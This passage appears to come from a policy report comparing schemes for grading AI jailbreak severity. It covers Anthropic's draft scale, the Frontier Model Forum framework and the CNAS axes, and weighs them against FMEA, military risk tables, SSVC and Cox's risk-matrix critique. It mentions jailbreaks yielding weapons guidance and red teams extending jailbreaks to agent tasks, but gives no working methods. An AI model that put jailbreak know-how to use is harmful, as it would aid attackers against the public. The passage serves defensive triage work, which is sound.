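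- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. If it works on only one vulnerability, it scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

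Unreliable answers lower the capability gain. If only an expert can tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, the attacker still needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

Assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessors stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

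They may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, no fix is available in the near term, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other open findings. The last reason would have covered the ChatGPT Agent flaws that CAISI found, which were dangerous only when combined with another weakness.

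Letting assessors raise a rating but not lower it makes sense if missing a dangerous jailbreak does more harm than repairing a minor one too soon. But it also means that they can't use their judgement to correct a rating that is too high. If they raise many ratings, the top level fills up and engineers can no longer use it to decide what to fix first.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its examples, set in that month, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model and gets it to find the flaw, which no other tool can do. Both jailbreaks rate as more severe than the one in a third example, which is set in the present. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, and so is the level. The model does the same thing in each example, but the rating depends on what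 other tools can do, so a developer who uses the scale has to recalculate its ratings as those tools improve.

That moving baseline is a problem when several models share a fault. Suppose five developers' models all give the same dangerous help. Each developer can score its own model's capability gain as zero because the other four already provide that help. Fixing one model would achieve little, but fixing all five would remove the help. CNAS wants the government to test reported jailbreaks against models from across the industry, which would at least reveal that the fault is shared.

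### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released its own version, which also covers only cyberattacks. According to *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, organisations without a common method may waste limited resources on lower-risk jailbreaks before dealing with dangerous ones. The framework is therefore one of the few published schemes that developers could use directly to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Executives from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed it.

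*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a scheme in which assessors score each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four factors. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Assessors add the scores, for a maximum total of 12. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the result.

Two invented jailbreaks show why a rating based on a simple total needs a ceiling and a floor. The first is public, easy to use and works on many tasks, but barely improves on existing tools. It scores 1 for gain and 3 for each of the other three criteria, a total of 10. The second gives an attacker expert help with many kinds of attack, but is very hard to find and use. It scores 3 for gain, 3 for scope and 0 for the rest, a total of 6. Engineers who went by totals alone would fix the first jailbreak before the more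 dangerous second one. A ceiling keeps the first jailbreak's rating from rising too high, and a floor keeps the second's from falling too low. CART's formula has no such ceiling, so a finding with the lowest severity score can still be rated P1.

The word "floor" means different things in the two schemes. In the Forum's framework, a large capability gain guarantees a minimum rating, which is a severity floor in the sense used for the repair queue. In Anthropic's draft, the floor is the level that results from all four scores, so a jailbreak with a very large gain could still start with a modest rating because it is narrow and hard to find. Its rating would then rise only if someone decided to raise it.

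The Forum describes Version 1.0 as preliminary and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly and whether higher ratings correspond to greater risk. If assessors often disagree, the framework would not have settled the argument over Fable 5.

### The axes that CNAS proposes

CNAS published its list in June, before the other two schemes came out. The list is meant to help government officials decide how to respond to a jailbreak. Most of its axes closely match axes in the other two schemes.

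| What assessors judge | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of the help it unlocks | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests or tasks | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| Ease of use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Part of diffusion |
| Ease of obtaining it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Length of task it works on | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |

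*Depth* distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one reply from one that lasts through a long conversation or a task the model carries out by itself. An attacker who needs help with 20 connected steps gains little from a jailbreak that fails after the first. CNAS notes that UK AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges in hours, but needed days to extend it to longer tasks with an AI agent.

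CNAS's axes apply to any subject, so officials could use them for finding A, in which the model helps with a biological weapon. A would rate high on unlocks and low on diffusion, as long as only the red team knows how to obtain the help. CNAS doesn't assign points or explain how to combine such ratings. It says only that a higher risk calls for a stronger and faster response, with options ranging from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities or withdrawing the model.

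### Why adding the scores is like multiplying

Expected harm multiplies probability by harm, while the jailbreak schemes add scores. The two methods can give the same ranking, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

*log(probability × harm) = log(probability) + log(harm)*

Suppose each additional point on any of Anthropic's axes makes a jailbreak three times as dangerous. With *g* for capability gain, *b* for breadth, *w* for ease of weaponization and *d* for discoverability, the danger is proportional to:

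*3ᵍ × 3ᵇ × 3ʷ × 3ᵈ = 3ᵍ⁺ᵇ⁺ʷ⁺ᵈ*

A jailbreak with a total of 9 is then nine times as dangerous as one with a total of 7. Gain and breadth represent harm, and the other two scores represent probability. So both schemes resemble ranking by expected harm, with a floor to guard against ratings that are too low. Apart from the floor, neither scheme gives large disasters more than proportional weight.

The resemblance is only rough. It holds only if a point represents the same ratio on every axis, and Anthropic describes only the final levels as exponential. If scores of 1 to 4 for capability gain had to cover everything from one death to a million, each step would multiply the harm by 100. Each step in discoverability would then have to make misuse 100 times as likely, which is implausible for a technique that is only slightly easier to find. The schemes also leave out the cost of a fix and how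 much harm it would remove, so a developer would have to add both before using the ratings to rank its fixes.

### Likelihood without any record of misuse

Both schemes define "likelihood" as how easily someone could obtain and use the method, so assessors don't need to know whether anyone has misused it. This suits catastrophic findings, where waiting for evidence of misuse would be too dangerous.

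Likelihood also depends on how much people want what a jailbreak unlocks. A jailbreak that anyone can copy will do little damage if hardly anyone wants the result, while a well-funded criminal group with a strong motive may do a great deal of damage with a difficult one. In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, and a separate tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), uses records of past exploitation to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber draws on both systems for lessons about rating jailbreaks, but a counterpart of EPSS for jailbreaks would need comparable records of how people misuse AI models.

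The harm also depends on where the model is running. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft thinks people should judge the severity of an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. The same jailbreak is more dangerous in an agent that can open a company's customer records than in a chatbot that can only write text. A developer that sells both products might need to rate the jailbreak separately for each.

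Neither scheme can rank the invented queue, because none of the four findings in it is a cyber jailbreak. Extending the schemes to other subjects would take more than new wording. B, the bad replies in conversations about self-harm, gives no attacker any new ability, so its capability gain is zero. Under Anthropic's rule, the assessors would stop there and label B "Informational", although it causes ten expected deaths a year. A would get a full assessment. A developer that applied the scale to its whole queue would therefore rank misuse above accidental harm before anyone had estimated the harm from either.

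### Developers who grade themselves

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by criteria that outsiders can't see. They argue that developers have a reason to underrate these jailbreaks, because admitting to a universal jailbreak undermines the claim that a model withstood outside testing. Legal scholars have also warned that a written record of a danger could help people who sue the developer for negligence.

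Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, the non-profit that tested the cost of jailbreaks. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers. In FAR.AI's experience, developers listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetable and don't guarantee that they will act. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

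These are reasons to suspect that developers grade too low, but they don't show how often it happens. Independent experts could measure that by regrading a set of jailbreaks without knowing the developers' ratings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also have an interest in the outcome, since researchers who report jailbreaks gain when developers take the reports more seriously.

A published scale reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If each point triples the danger, an assessor who takes one point off each of the four axes reduces the implied danger by a factor of 81, though each deduction looks small. Anthropic's rule against lowering the level doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after the assessor has chosen the scores.

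Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft and want similar scales for other catastrophic risks. They suggest that developers write criteria detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the case in published statistics. Later, an independent organisation could do the grading, much as the CERT Coordination Center has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. CNAS would give the task to two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency. Government grading would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but in the Fable 5 case the government was also a party to the disagreement.

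Outsiders also find it harder to question the ratings of biological findings. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 to Anthropic without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it once they and the company agree on timing. Researchers in Anthropic's programme for CBRN jailbreaks have to sign such an agreement and need the company's consent to disclose anything, even after a fix. Some secrecy is reasonable for a finding like A, but it may also prevent anyone outside the company from learning that A received a low rating.

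### Failure mode analysis in the car industry

Engineers had similar arguments long before AI developers did. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) began in the US military in the 1940s, and carmakers later adopted it. Engineers list the ways a product could fail and give each failure three scores from 1 to 10: severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection (how likely existing checks are to miss it). They traditionally multiplied the scores to get a *risk priority number* of up to 1,000.

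Multiplying the ratings can give a severe failure the same score as a minor one. A failure that could kill someone but rarely happens might score 10 × 3 × 7 = 210, and a common annoyance might also score 3 × 10 × 7 = 210.

Multiplying these scores was also a mistake. In a widely used version of the occurrence scale, a 3 means about 1 failure in 100,000 and a 7 means about 1 in 100. Going from 3 to 7 therefore makes the failure 1,000 times as common but raises the product by a factor of only 2.3. Since the occurrence scale is already roughly logarithmic, adding the scores would have come closer to expected harm.

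In the repair queue, A and B both score 10 for severity. Suppose the developer gives A a 3 for occurrence, because its annual probability is 1 in 100,000, and a 9 for detection, because monitoring would probably miss the misuse. B gets a 7 for occurrence, because 1% of the conversations go wrong, and a 3 for detection, because the failures show up in the records. Multiplying the three scores gives 270 for A and 210 for B, so A is fixed first. If A's probability were 1 in a million, its occurrence score would drop to 2 and its product to 180, so B would be fixed first. Either way, the comparison is unreliable because A's probability is per year and B's failure rate is per conversation.

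In 2019 the *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, from American and German car industry groups, replaced the product of the three scores with a table. Engineers look up the scores and read off a high, medium or low priority for action. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The rare fatal failure in the earlier example now gets high priority, and the common annoyance gets medium. But even a failure with a severity of 10 gets low priority if its occurrence score is 1, which means that engineers have practically ruled it out.

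A and B both get high priority in this table, so it doesn't determine which to fix first. Carmakers give the top severity score, 10, to any failure that endangers people's health or safety. A brake fault that could kill one driver therefore gets the same score as a failure that could kill a million people.

### The US military's risk table

Engineers using MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's 2012 standard for system safety, assign each hazard one of four severity categories and one of five probability levels, then look up the risk for that combination. A sixth probability level covers hazards that engineers have eliminated. The probabilities below are the standard's own examples, for the lifetime of an item.

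| Probability over the item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in 1,000,000) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

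The table leans towards severity, since a catastrophic hazard never falls below "Medium", however improbable, unless engineers eliminate it. If a model's life is one year, A is catastrophic and remote, which makes it "Serious", and B is catastrophic and frequent, which makes it "High". B therefore goes first, although a supporter of putting catastrophic findings first might expect the table to favour A.

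This is because "Catastrophic" starts at a single death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million, and there is no higher category. One death and a million deaths get the same severity rating, so A and B differ only in probability, and B is far more probable.

If A's probability fell to 1 in 2 million, it would drop to "Medium" and tie with D, the insults, which are negligible but frequent. The rating of C, the false information, depends on how the developer groups the answers. If the answers are rated one at a time, most are negligible and C is "Medium". But if some wrong answers about medicines kill people every year, those answers are catastrophic and frequent and belong at the top with B.

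A developer could fix the main problem by adding severity categories, since the standard permits alternative definitions with formal approval. More levels, like those in the scale by Wisakanto and colleagues, would separate A from B on severity. The developer would then have to decide how large a difference in probability offsets each step in severity.

The military system's rule on who can accept a risk may also be worth copying unchanged. Under Defense Department policy, accepting a "High" risk takes a more senior official than accepting a "Medium" one. If AI developers did the same, the engineer who graded problem A could not also decide to leave it open for a year.

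### Decision trees for software flaws

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed, uses no scores at all. An analyst answers a series of questions about a software flaw and follows the branches of a tree to a decision. In the version used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the questions are:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a working demonstration?
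- Can attackers automate the early steps of an attack?
- Would they gain partial or total control of the software?
- How much would an attack harm essential services and the public?

The four possible decisions are Track, Track* (watching the flaw more closely), Attend and Act. "Act" means repairing the flaw as soon as possible, and it applies only to flaws that someone is already exploiting.

A can reach "Attend" at most, because nobody has seen it in real use and the red team has kept its method private. SSVC wasn't designed for a fault like B, which harms people without any attacker, but the closest answer to its question about exploitation is that it is happening now. If both faults get the same answers to the other questions and the harm to the public is in the top class, B ranks above A on every branch. That class starts where several deaths are likely, so ten deaths and a million again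 count the same.

This is close to the rule of giving priority to harm that is already happening. It suits ordinary software because attackers never exploit most of the flaws that researchers find, and a company can often patch a flaw soon after the first attacks. Neither reason applies well to A, where the first clear sign of misuse could be the catastrophe itself.

SSVC lets each organisation write its own decision tree. A developer could first ask whether a finding could contribute to mass death, and assign every "yes" to "Attend" or higher. Anyone who read the tree could see where the developer had set this severity floor. In a weighted total, the same preference might be hidden in the choice of points.

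### How a risk table can reverse the order

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that tables like the military one can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. He measured risk as probability times severity, which is expected harm.

His simplest case is a table with two rows and two columns. Probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each scale is split at 0.5. A hazard is High if both values are above 0.5, Low if both are below, and Medium otherwise. In this example, more severe hazards are rarer, and probability and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is Low, and its risk (probability times severity) is 0.14. One with a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is Medium, but its risk is only 0.065.

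Every Medium hazard on that line has a smaller risk than every Low hazard. The Low hazards have both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so their risks are above 0.125. The Medium hazards have one value below 0.25 and the other above 0.5, so their risks are below 0.125. An engineer who fixed the Medium hazards first would choose the smaller risk every time, which is worse than choosing at random. Repair queues often have a similar pattern, because the worst faults tend to cause harm rarely and the common ones tend to do little damage each time.

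Cox also considered the modest requirement that every hazard in the top class be a greater risk than every hazard in the bottom class. Under this requirement, no hazard in the lowest probability band can get a top rating, however severe the harm. That band includes probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, so some of its hazards have a risk close to zero, lower than that of some hazards in the bottom class.

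A severity floor that gives catastrophic risks the highest rating at any probability must sometimes rank a smaller expected harm above a larger one. Its supporters knowingly accept this because the floor protects against probability estimates that are too low. A developer who uses a rating table because it seems to approximate expected harm may reverse the order without noticing.

The military table can rank a hazard above another with 250,000 times as many expected deaths. A hazard with a 2 in a million chance of killing one person is rated "Serious", with 0.000002 expected deaths. A hazard with a 1 in 2 million chance of killing a million people is rated only "Medium", with 0.5 expected deaths.

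Cox proved that this can happen, but how often it does depends on the hazards. He found that typical tables can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Many of the remaining pairs receive the same rating.

The jailbreak schemes have a milder version of this problem because their scores are whole numbers. Suppose a perfect assessor would give one jailbreak 2.4 on each of four axes and another 1.6. Both round to 2 on every axis and total 8. If each point triples the danger, the first jailbreak is about 34 times as dangerous as the second. Finer scores would separate them, but only if assessors can reliably tell a 2.4 from a 1.6.
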